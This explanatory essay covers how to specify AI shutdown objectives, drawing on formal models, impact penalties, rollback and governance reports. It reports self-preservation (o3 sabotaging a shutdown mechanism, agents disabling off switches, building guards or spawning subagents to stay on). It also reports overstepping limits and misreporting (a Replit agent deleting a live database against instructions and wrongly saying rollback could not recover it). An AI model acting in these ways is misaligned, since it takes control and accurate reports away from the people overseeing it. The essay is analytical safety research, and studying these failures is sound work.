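Experiments suggest that the wording of a shutdown instruction affects how language models respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". When they added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, avoidance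 increased in the models that already showed it. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The results fit that reading, but the models may also have been responding to the more dramatic tone, as language models often do. Some agents may not care about their copies at all. The same work points out that an agent's goals may be about itself in particular, in which case a copy's success or failure would not matter to it.

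Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to give any successor it builds the same goal because, like human developers, it would risk creating something it can't control. Gwern objected that a goal about one's own shutdown gives no reason to care what other systems do. His objection seems stronger for an agent that has received the stop signal. Once the agent is off, a successor can affect its utility only by switching it back on, so the agent has reason only to make sure the successor won't do that.

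### How formal models define an agent's end

Mathematical models of agents can define shutdown exactly, usually by leaving out the features that cause trouble on the building site. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Death means that the agent receives no more percepts and so takes no more actions.

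AIXI's predictions make room for this because the probabilities it assigns to the possible percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. After a history h and an action a,

probability of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is the agent's model of its environment and the sum runs over every possible percept e. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent expects to die at that step with probability 0.03.

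"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent maximising its total reward behaves as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on the sign of its other rewards. If it knows its environment and its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, because it can do better by surviving. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, they lie between −1 and 0, so death becomes the best outcome available and the agent seeks it. Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally makes no difference to such an agent, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0.

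Negative rewards are therefore another way to write a shutdown objective without describing the off state. But death is permanent by definition in this model, so there are no restarts. Suspending an agent to disk doesn't count as death if somebody later resumes it with its memory intact, because the next percept still arrives, however long the gap.

If the agent could be restarted, it may again have a reason to build the guard program. Suppose it loses 1 point for every minute it runs, and a restart would keep it running for N minutes. At the table's 1% chance of a restart, an agent that ends its process immediately loses 0.01 × N points on average. If it first spends five minutes building a guard that reduces the chance to 0.1%, it loses an average of 5 + 0.001 × N points. The guard is worth building only if a restart would last more than about 556 minutes, or a little over nine hours.

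Penalising the agent's running time improves on maximising the chance of being off, because it discourages the agent from spending time on precautions. But it equally discourages taking the time to lower the panel, and the agent gains nothing by lowering it, so it drops the panel. The penalty also applies only to the agent's own running time, so the agent could start a subagent within seconds and leave it to build guards for years.

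Martin and colleagues also found that when AIXI has to learn about its environment, each risk it survives makes it more confident that the risk was never there, because the only observation that could correct it is its own death. Its estimate of the chance of dying from the actions it actually takes eventually falls to zero. The researchers warn that real, computable agents may behave differently, and describe giving an agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself as "a significant design challenge".

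Gunter and colleagues also represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave. They asked whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. For agents that come close to maximising their reward, they proved that a small enough change adds less than one step to the bound on the expected time to shutdown, provided that the agent does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that looks almost exactly like a safe one but has a way out. If the new setting contains such a state, even an arbitrarily small change can make the agent unsafe. A suspended process with a wake-up timer would be a practical example, since an operator might think the machine is off.

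Neither model includes copies of the agent. Models that do include them let the environment copy a program from one machine to another and delete it, so the designer has to decide whose future rewards count as the agent's own. If location defines the agent, moving its program to another computer ends it, even though the program keeps running there. If the contents of its memory define it, it survives until the last copy is deleted. A shutdown objective based on location could therefore reward the agent for moving to another computer, while one based on memory could reward it for finding and deleting every backup.

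### Is shutdown easy to specify?

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives, and their main comparison is with human flourishing. They suggest defining shutdown by computing power, so that the agent's goal would be to bring its own usage below a threshold. They also think the goal would be easy to teach, because developers could train a system in an environment with a shutdown button and give it a large reward each time it presses the button.

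Shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, but it is still hard to specify. A threshold on computing power doesn't cover the crane, and an agent can get below it by moving its work to computers that the measurement leaves out. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that training might lead a system to value the button rather than the shutdown, and to disconnect the button so that it can press it without switching off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another possible failure. If a system learns to treat progress towards shutdown as rewarding in itself, it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward.

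Conitzer develops a similar proposal, but his objective also requires the shutdown to be quick and graceful. He wants speed because an agent that can shut down but waits may use the time to make major changes in the world, either to ensure that its plan succeeds or to prepare a backup. Even when explicitly asked to shut down quickly, a language model trained to complete every objective it receives might finish its other work first.

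Conitzer then compares three versions of the goal. An agent that aims to press the button may find a way to press it without switching off, and then acquire resources to make sure the press has registered, or press it repeatedly. An agent that aims to be off may get there another way, such as by blowing up the world. So he suggests a combined goal, which is to shut itself down by pressing the button.

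The combined goal rules out the disconnected button and the explosion. It still allows precautions before the button press, and it leaves open what "itself" covers. Conitzer raises an unusual form of this last problem. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide. Such an agent might spend its last moments helping other AI systems shut down, because its choice to help would be evidence that they are helping it. He thinks it might be enough to specify that the agent should shut down without help from other AIs, but he presents the case mainly as a reason for caution.

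Much of the disagreement comes from what each side includes in "shutdown". Goldstein and Robinson are probably right that it is easier to say when a process has stopped than to say what a good life is. Conitzer's requirements concern how the agent stops, and they conflict on the building site, where the quickest option, A, drops the panel and a more graceful one takes longer. How much delay is acceptable depends on what the agent is doing when the signal arrives. An agent sorting files can stop at once, but one holding a concrete panel over a road needs a few more minutes. Thorstad similarly defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour.

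## Could the agent be told to have as little further effect as possible?

An objective that depends only on whether the agent is running does not penalize the guard program, the welded door or the destroyed spare computers. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for side effects, so that the agent switches itself off and changes as little else as possible. Arbital therefore lists the shutdown utility function under the low-impact problem.

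*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, illustrates the general problem with a puzzle from Yudkowsky. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate, "and do nothing else". Making the strawberries takes great ability, but low-impact research is about the instruction to do nothing else. Shutdown involves only that instruction, and it looks like the easy case because an agent that only has to stop has no work left to cause side effects.

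### Without a task, the baseline decides everything

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wrote the agent's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. To calculate R, a designer needs two things. One is a null policy, π₀, which is the behaviour that counts as the agent doing nothing. The other is a distance, d, between possible futures. If F(π) is the probability distribution over futures when the agent follows policy π, then

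R(π) = d(F(π), F(π₀)).

A distance is never negative, and the distance from anything to itself is 0.

After the stop signal the agent has no task, so u is the same for every policy and the agent just minimises R. The smallest possible value of R is 0, which the null policy π₀ achieves, so the agent will follow π₀ or another policy with R = 0. The designer's choice of baseline therefore determines the shutdown behaviour. This holds for any distance, any positive μ and any level of ability, as long as the agent can carry out π₀ exactly.

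On the building site, the column for further effect uses option A as the null policy, so the agent chooses A, and the concrete panel may fall on someone. As intended, the penalty keeps the agent from building the guard program in E, which now incurs a penalty of 6 for departing from A. But lowering the load also departs from A, so it incurs a penalty of 4.

Combining the penalty with the earlier objective gives the same result. Suppose the designer scores each option by its chance of staying off, minus μ times its further effect. The guard adds 0.009 to the chance and 6 to the effect, so E scores lower than A once μ exceeds 0.0015. B and C have the same 0.990 chance of staying off as A but larger further effects, so they score lower than A at every positive μ.

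Now suppose the designer makes B the null policy. B scores 0, and A scores 4 if the distance is the same in both directions. The table doesn't give the other distances from B, but if d obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), E must be at least 6 − 4 = 2 away from B, C at least 9 − 4 = 5 and D at least 70 − 4 = 66. B alone has the lowest score, as A did before. C or D would also win if the designer made it the null policy, even though D is three days of demolition.

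### Three ways to score a coin

The argument above requires a distance that is zero at the null policy, and some natural formulas don't have this property. One such formula measures how far things end up from their average position under the null policy. Suppose somebody will toss a fair coin the day after the signal, and we score tails as 0, heads as 1, and a coin on its edge as 0.5. Under the null policy the average is 0.5. If the agent leaves the coin alone, it lands on heads or tails, and the distance is 0.5 either way. If the agent builds a device that catches the coin and holds it on its edge, the distance is 0.

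The agent therefore scores better by freezing the coin than by leaving it alone. With a thousand coins, leaving them alone lowers its score by 500, while freezing them all doesn't lower it. The same is true of most uncertain things, including the weather, prices and people's movements. If the site manager arrives at seven on half of all mornings and at nine on the rest, the agent improves its score by making him always arrive at eight. An agent with this objective would have a reason to control everything it can reach, even though its designer meant it to leave things alone.

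Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing probabilities. They suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on every measurement count as the same. The penalty is then the largest change in the probability of any such group of worlds:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

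Here V is a full set of values for the measurements, X is the event that the AI is turned on, and ¬X is the event that it is not. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the probabilities of heads and tails stay at 0.5 each and the score is 0. Forcing the coin to land on heads raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 1, which gives a score of 0.5. Holding the coin on its edge raises the probability of that outcome from 0 to 1, which gives a score of 1.

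Naiff and Goel restate the proposal with a slightly different formula, the expected distance between the measurements in the actual world and those in the baseline world. The score depends on whether the two worlds share a coin toss. If they do, leaving the coin alone scores 0. If each world has its own toss, the two results differ half the time, so leaving the coin alone scores 0.5. Interfering also scores 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between the two, as it was when every outcome had equal utility.

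| What the agent does | Distance from the average | Largest change in probability | Expected distance, separate tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forces heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holds the coin on its edge | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Comparing probabilities gives the intended answer here, but it also gives a score of 0 to an agent that turns the coin over after it lands, because heads and tails were equally likely to begin with. Armstrong and Levinstein see a similar weakness in a more abstract version of the comparison. A powerful AI might produce futures whose distribution looks formally similar to the baseline but in practice serves the AI's goal. An agent with no task has no reason either to exploit such weaknesses or to avoid doing so.

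### Which other problems remain without a task

After the stop signal, the designer no longer has to tune the penalty's weight, μ, which is one of the hardest problems with impact penalties. A working agent does nothing if μ is too large and may do serious damage if it is too small. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could lower μ through a million harmless steps, only for the next step to skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous. An agent with no task behaves the same way at every positive μ.

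Offsetting, in which an agent cancels the effects of its own work to bring the world back towards the baseline, mostly disappears too. An agent that has followed the null policy since the signal has nothing to cancel. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, demonstrated offsetting in a small simulated world where an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Under some penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

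Offsetting can occur again if the designer rewards anything beyond the null policy. If the building agent earns a bonus for stopping its purchasing program, it can stop the program, collect the bonus and order the same steel itself, so that the lorries arrive as they would have anyway. Offsetting can also occur if the baseline starts before the signal. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on, and an agent that used this baseline at shutdown would have a reason to undo its earlier work.

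Chaotic systems pose another problem, because tiny differences in them grow into large ones. A crude measure that counts every altered variable would therefore give the maximum penalty to practically any action. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They want to count this as low impact because almost anything could have swung the result, so they look for penalties on changes that someone could have predicted.

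The crude measure works for a shutdown objective only if the agent can follow the null policy exactly and so score 0. If the null policy is to end the process at the signal, an agent that spends even a millisecond choosing what to do has already used electricity and warmed the air around its computer. All its remaining options then have the maximum penalty, so demolishing the site scores the same as switching off.

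A penalty on predictable changes avoids that tie, but it makes impact depend on the agent's own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this model will change as the agent learns, and the agent's idea of low impact may drift away from ours. The agent could also reduce its measured impact by altering only the model.

Backup agents cause a problem that remains almost entirely unsolved. Suppose two agents run the site, and each takes over if the other stops. The wall goes up whether the first agent carries on or follows the null policy, because the second agent would finish it. The two futures are nearly the same, so the first agent incurs almost no penalty for carrying on. With a task to complete, both agents could build a great deal while each calculates that it has made hardly any difference. Without a task, the first agent has no reason to carry on, but the penalty gives it very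 little reason to stop.

Armstrong and Levinstein note that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each one indifferent to the others' existence, but admit that this is a patch. It would not help with the purchasing program. The program's steel order is already part of the null future, so the agent scores 0 for leaving the program running.

### Measuring what the agent could still do

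Later researchers looked for measures that don't need a list of billions of variables. Two of the best-known ones measure changes in what the agent can do.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure is called relative reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is 1 if they are the same state, and otherwise shrinks with the number of steps between them:

reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ].

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is usually a number slightly below 1, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. If the agent is in state s and would have been in state s′ under the baseline, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

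d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. These need have nothing to do with the agent's task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to maximise that function. With ∅ as the null action,

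penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward for an action is its task reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where λ plays the same role as μ. The scale is normally Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that escapes shutdown gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it escape without being penalized.

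Both penalties are zero at the null action, so the argument about baselines applies to them. They also have their own defects as shutdown objectives. Relative reachability ignores gains in options, so an agent with no task would be indifferent between doing nothing and taking control of a second crane, as long as it lost no options.

Attainable utility preservation discourages the agent from switching itself off. Once it is off, it can't earn any auxiliary reward, so each Qᵢ falls to 0 and the penalty equals the scale. Switching off therefore lowers the agent's reward by λ, while staying on and sending no commands doesn't lower it at all. Turner and colleagues intended this, as they wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to bring it about. Somebody else must therefore turn the agent off. If the designer makes switching off the null action instead, the normal scale becomes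 0 and the formula divides by zero, so the designer would have to use Turner and colleagues' alternative, which sets the scale by the penalty for some mild action.

The Q-values are also 0 after shutdown, whatever the agent has left behind. They are the same whether a panel is resting safely on the ground or lying on top of someone, because its position doesn't affect what a switched-off agent can achieve. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can also avoid a penalty on gains in its own ability by creating a subagent that it doesn't control and letting the subagent gain the ability.

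### Why the stepwise baseline ignores a falling panel

Turner and colleagues also introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that step, whatever the agent did before. The agent incurs a penalty for each effect once, when it acts, so it has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, breaking has become the default outcome. Turner and colleagues give a numerical example in which an agent has two steps to disable its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the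 switch at the next step. The penalty is only 1, even though disabling the switch lets the agent run indefinitely instead of shutting down.

Researchers account for delayed effects with inaction rollouts. They simulate a future in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and compare it with one in which the agent does nothing from the start. An agent that drops a vase is therefore penalized for breaking it at the moment it lets go.

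Rollouts penalize the agent for starting something dangerous, but they don't give it a reason to stop it afterwards. Krakovna explains this in the LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), using the example of a car that accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the collision adds no further penalty. Braking would probably add one, because it changes the default outcome.

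When the stop signal arrives, the building agent already has the panel in the air. A stepwise penalty penalizes it for lowering the panel but not for dropping it, because the panel would also fall if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a milder version of this problem in 2018. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so a penalty that compares outcomes with that crash doesn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. They define the null action as having the same effect as turning the agent off for one step, which amounts to choosing option A one step at a time. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but acknowledge that this is hard to define without referring to the task.

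In the comments on the 2020 post, one reader asked whether an impact measure should account for how good or bad the baseline is. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not standards for judging performance. Using a baseline this way is reasonable for a working agent, which has a task reward to guide its actions. After the stop signal the task reward is gone, and an agent that minimises its impact treats what happens by default as what should happen.

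### A test with an off switch

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds, each with its own possible side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner permanently, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. It earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. By default they used 30 auxiliary reward functions with random values, though they found that five were enough.

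In the off-switch world, the agent would shut down before reaching its goal unless it disabled the switch within two steps. The best result was for the agent to leave the switch alone and lose the reward. The full method, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, achieved the best result in all five worlds. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline did so in three, and an ordinary learning agent with no penalty did so in two.

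Changing one part of the method at a time showed which parts mattered. The agent disabled the switch when the method penalised only losses of ability, and also when the agent learned without a model and so could compare only one step at a time. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of formula affects whether an agent tolerates an off switch, at least in very simple settings. It doesn't show what the agent should do on a building site, because the off-switch world was designed so that nothing depended on the agent once it was off, which made immediate shutdown harmless.

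### Recent attempts to choose a better baseline

Recent work still uses these baselines, sometimes in narrower forms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only harmful changes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, because the measures require an observable environment state and such agents can work where nobody can observe it fully.

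*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with that difficulty by counting side effects only on external systems that a contract lists, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes one of these compared with a null action, and the agent can't easily reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The steel order would count if the contract covered purchases, but the falling panel would count only if the contract listed the crane. The contract can also specify the null action, in which case its writers choose the baseline.

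Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend attainable utility preservation to AI agents and prove that, above some penalty weight, the agent always takes the designer's baseline action. They allow the baseline to be something other than inaction, such as the action that does least harm on a known measure. On the building site, that action might well be B or C if the measure is good. But low impact was appealing because the designer didn't have to specify which effects are harmful, and a least-harm baseline requires the designer to do so.

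A baseline could also be learned. In the discussion of the 2020 post, Turner suggested training a simple policy to represent what should normally happen, and measuring impact against it. For shutdown, a designer might train this policy on examples of how competent site managers leave their work when someone calls them away. In situations that resemble the examples, the agent would then stop roughly as those managers do.

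The choice of distance would matter again whenever the agent couldn't follow the learned policy. Suppose the policy is to lower the panel, but the hoist has jammed. The agent can leave the panel hanging and warn people to keep clear, or release the cable. If the distance depends mainly on where the panel ends up, a panel that crashed to the ground is closer to a lowered panel than one still in the air, so the agent releases the cable.

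## Should the agent undo what it has already done?

An impact penalty that starts at the stop signal counts only changes made after the signal, so the agent leaves an open trench or a half-built wall as it is. A designer who dislikes that result could ask the agent to put things back before it switches off. Arbital's "abort" utility function partly does this, since it has the agent cancel its earlier plans and actions.

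### Hazards that only the agent can remove

The case for restoration is that a stopped agent may leave dangers that nobody else knows how to remove. Suppose the building agent holds the sides of its trench apart with hydraulic props, which it has adjusted every night as the ground settled. The agent knows a safe order for releasing them, but the site manager doesn't, and a wrong guess could collapse the trench onto whoever is in it. Similarly, an agent that has changed 10,000 customer entries can reverse the changes from its own log much faster than a clerk could find them.

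*Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (Filan, 2019) describes a more serious hazard, which Filan credits to Adam Gleave. A system is building a nuclear power plant that can already run and soon will, but the system has not yet added the safety features. Without them, the plant will release dangerous radiation. Filan thinks the system should add them. A penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline discourages this, just as it discourages lowering the concrete panel.

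The example is a good reason to let an agent do some more work, but not to make it restore the site to its original state. The site was presumably empty land before the system arrived, and turning a nearly finished reactor back into empty land would take far longer than fitting the missing parts. The site manager only needs the trench not to collapse, and the agent could achieve that by filling it in, by removing the props in the right order with nobody inside, or by explaining that order to her.

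An agent that minimises the distance from the building site as it was before work began chooses D, the three-day demolition, from the table of options. D scores 5, and the next best option, C, scores 88. Lowering the concrete panel instead of dropping it improves the score by only 10, while pulling down the structure and filling the trench improves it by another 85. The remaining 5 points are for disturbed ground, so even after D the agent has a reason to spend further weeks on the turf.

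A one-hour deadline would exclude D. If C, the site manager's likely choice, fits within the hour, it then has the lowest score of the remaining options. But this result depends on the table listing only a few options. The agent could also use the hour to swing the crane through the half-built wall. If rubble counts as closer to bare ground than a half-built wall does, that option would score lower than C.

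### The objections of 2015

Soares and colleagues first objected to the time that dismantling takes. The people who pressed the button may have done so because they no longer trusted the agent, and under option D it keeps controlling cranes for three more days.

The agent also gains a reason to resist being stopped again. Suppose the demolition has reduced the distance from 100 to 70 after one day, and the site manager, alarmed, goes to cut the power. The agent finishes at 70 if she succeeds, but at 5 if it locks her out until the work is done. A restoration objective therefore recreates the conflict that the stop button was meant to prevent. A designer could add a second button, but that button would need its own objective.

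Their other objection was the risk of perverse instantiation, as with the solvents in the river. To show how easily a search finds unintended solutions, they cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

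Restoration is especially exposed to this problem because its score depends only on whether things match their earlier state. If the comparison covers only the building site, the agent can dump solvent in the river without lowering its score. If the designer adds the river, the agent can dump the solvent in a quarry instead. The designer could extend the comparison to the whole world, but it would then include many things that nobody wants restored, such as what people remember.

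In another of Filan's test cases, a system paints a car pink, as its owner asked. By default, the owner will notice and post about it, which changes many computers and many people's minds in ways that are hard to reverse. If the system must complete its task but otherwise keep the world as it was, it has a reason to trick the owner into thinking the colour hasn't changed. After a stop signal, its task no longer gives it a reason to keep the car pink, so it could also strip off the paint.

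### As it was, or as it would have been

A designer who still wants the agent to restore the world has to choose which state it should aim for. The agent could aim for the world as it was before it acted, or for the world as it would be now if it had never acted. After a few months these can differ a great deal, because other people and the weather will also have changed things.

Suppose that while the agent was working, the owner's electricians laid a cable across the plot to a neighbouring workshop. Suppose also that the agent put out a fire in the site hut that it had not caused.

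| What happened after the agent began work | To restore the site as it was | To restore the site as it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians laid a cable that the owner had ordered the year before | Dig up the cable | Leave the cable |
| Electricians laid a cable that the owner ordered because the agent's trench made it cheap | Dig up the cable | Dig up the cable |
| The agent put out a fire that would have destroyed the hut | Leave the hut | Destroy the hut |

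Restoring the site as it was erases the electricians' work in both cases, because that work came later. Restoring the site as it would have been without the agent protects their work only if it didn't depend on the agent. Once people build on what an agent has done, much of their work does depend on the agent, and they would lose that work. The agent would also have a reason to bring back any misfortune it had prevented, like the agent that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

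Someone also has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. A photograph of the site from March can't show this, because the site might have changed since then even if the agent had never come. Suppose the agent gives a probability p that the cable would be there anyway, and assigns a penalty of 1 if the site differs from how it would have been. Leaving the cable then has an expected penalty of 1 − p and digging it up has an expected penalty of p, so the agent leaves it at p = 0.6 and digs it up at p = 0.4. The owner could help with the estimate by saying why he ordered the cable. But for most changes, such as the price of steel in a town where the agent has been the biggest buyer, nobody would know what would have happened without the agent.

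Turner rejected both targets in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced attainable utility preservation. One of his requirements is that a measure should not reward an agent for making the world more "like it (was / would have been)". His method therefore gives a stopped agent no reason to demolish anything, but it also gives the agent no reason to stop its purchasing program. Among his open questions, Turner notes that an agent's existing operations don't necessarily shut down when the agent does, and asks whether that matters in practice.

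### Can people trust the agent's repairs?

In the comments on the post, Filan objected that Turner's method gives the agent no reason to undo a large change caused by its own mistake or by a natural disaster, because the method then measures impact from the changed world.

Filan compared this with a known problem in robotics. A robot that learns to walk by copying people will sometimes make a small error, which puts it in a position that people rarely get into. It has few examples to copy there, so it makes a larger error. A robot that learns from a reward for walking tends to recover, because the reward still applies in unusual positions. Filan claimed only that Turner's method preserves errors, not that it makes them grow. A measure that compares the world with its starting state, or with a world in which the agent never acted, would tend to reduce errors.

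Turner replied that if an agent has done something bad and people are moving to shut it down, its model of the world is probably still wrong. The agent failed to predict that people would dislike its first action, so he saw no reason to expect a better result from a second. He thought it should do nothing, "letting us clean up the mess". He also warned that an agent with a reason to offset its effects could keep doing and undoing things indefinitely.

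Filan agreed that if an agent infers from people's attempt to stop it that it has done something bad, it should probably do nothing and let them fix things. He was more concerned about the time before anyone reacts, which could be long if people don't understand what has happened. He also thought that many errors don't come from a faulty model. An agent might foresee an earthquake, know that one was possible but unlikely, or take a sensible action that happens to turn out badly. He still wanted it to limit the damage in such cases.

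How strongly a stop signal suggests that the agent's model is wrong depends on how often people press the button for other reasons. Suppose the model is badly wrong in 5% of runs, and people stop 80% of those. If they also stop 20% of the sound runs, because money has run out or plans have changed, then a stop raises the probability of a faulty model from 5% to about 17%. If they stop only 1% of the sound runs, it rises to about 81%. Turner's argument is therefore strong for an emergency button that people rarely press, but much weaker for a switch they use routinely.

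It also matters which part of the model is wrong. An agent can misjudge what people want and still know how much a concrete panel weighs. Filan made a similar distinction when he agreed that an agent shouldn't attempt repairs with the broken parts of its model. But the agent may not know which parts those are. If it gave a 1% chance to the accident that has just happened, it may have been unlucky, or the true chance may have been 30%, and one accident isn't enough evidence to tell which.

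These doubts are a much stronger reason to avoid a long repair than a short one. Lowering the panel takes ten minutes and relies on knowledge the agent has used successfully all day, while dismantling the site takes three days and relies on hundreds of new judgements, any of which may involve the faulty part of the model. Turner's alternative also has a drawback, because people can clean up only the hazards they know about. If the agent described the props and left the trench alone, the site manager could check its account before acting on it. But a description wouldn't help with the panel, which may fall before she finishes reading.

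### Rollback and compensation

Software engineers use a more limited form of restoration called rollback. A program saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state at a given moment, and returns to it if something goes wrong. If the program has changed anything outside itself, it also needs compensating actions, which are new steps that counteract the old ones. In one common arrangement, called the saga pattern, engineers divide a long job into small transactions and pair each one with another that compensates for it.

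*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback among six ways for a control system to interrupt an agent. The control system, which is separate from the agent's reasoning, keeps a list of the external changes made since a checkpoint. To roll back, it restores the checkpoint and carries out the compensating action for each change, where one exists. Blocking a command is enough until it leaves the system, but after that somebody has to compensate for it.

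Suppose the stop signal arrives after the purchasing program has taken three steps since its last checkpoint. It has entered a steel order in the site's database, paid the supplier £8,000, and told a crane crew by email to come on Thursday.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the order in the database | Mark the order as cancelled | An entry in the log |
| Pay the supplier £8,000 | Ask for a refund | A £400 cancellation fee, if the supplier agrees to refund the rest |
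| Email the crane crew | Send a second email that cancels the first | Two emails, and perhaps another job that the crew has turned down |

Tallam classifies actions by whether a system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. In this example, it can compensate fully for the database entry and partly for the payment. It can't compensate for an email, since nobody can unsend it and a correction doesn't make the crew forget the original. Tallam wants the people who write an agent's rules to classify its actions in advance and require explicit permission for the irreversible ones.

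The list of changes has to be stored where the rollback won't erase it. If the only record of the payment is in the purchasing program's own memory, the program will have no record of anything to refund once it returns to its checkpoint. The refund request also needs a unique reference, because a program that gets no reply may resend it and receive the money twice.

Besides restoring the world as it was or aiming for the world as it would have been without the agent, the designer can choose rollback, which reverses only the steps on the agent's own list. Restoring a whole database from a backup has the same defect as restoring the site as it was, since it deletes whatever the clerks have entered in the meantime. Compensating for one order leaves their entries alone and doesn't require anyone to imagine a world without the agent. But it doesn't undo indirect effects, such as a competitor raising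 its prices after hearing about the order.

Undoing one agent's actions can disrupt another's work. If a scheduling program has already booked a road closure for Thursday's steel delivery, cancelling the delivery leaves the road closed unnecessarily. Tallam proposes a standard method for detecting such conflicts, but somebody must still decide whose work takes priority. Saving checkpoints also takes storage and time, and more of both as the agent's working memory grows. According to Tallam, current systems fall furthest short of the design on rollback. The working prototype covers only the part that makes policy decisions, so it doesn't show how well an agent can reverse its actions in practice.

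In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes, and then told him that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, because Replit kept a way to restore the database that didn't depend on the agent's judgement. This is only one case, but it fits Turner's argument closely, because the agent that caused the damage was also wrong about how to repair it.

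### Giving the job to somebody else

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar approach in its companion report on AI agents. The report defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. That may be the organisation that deployed the agent, the platform provider, or both.

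This takes restoration out of the shutdown objective. The agent can switch off at once and leave the repairs to the people who take over, and it has no unfinished demolition that would give it a reason to resist a second interruption. Those people can also decide to keep some of its work, which an agent that minimises a distance can't do. The companion report mentions tools that would help them, such as Google Cloud's proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together.

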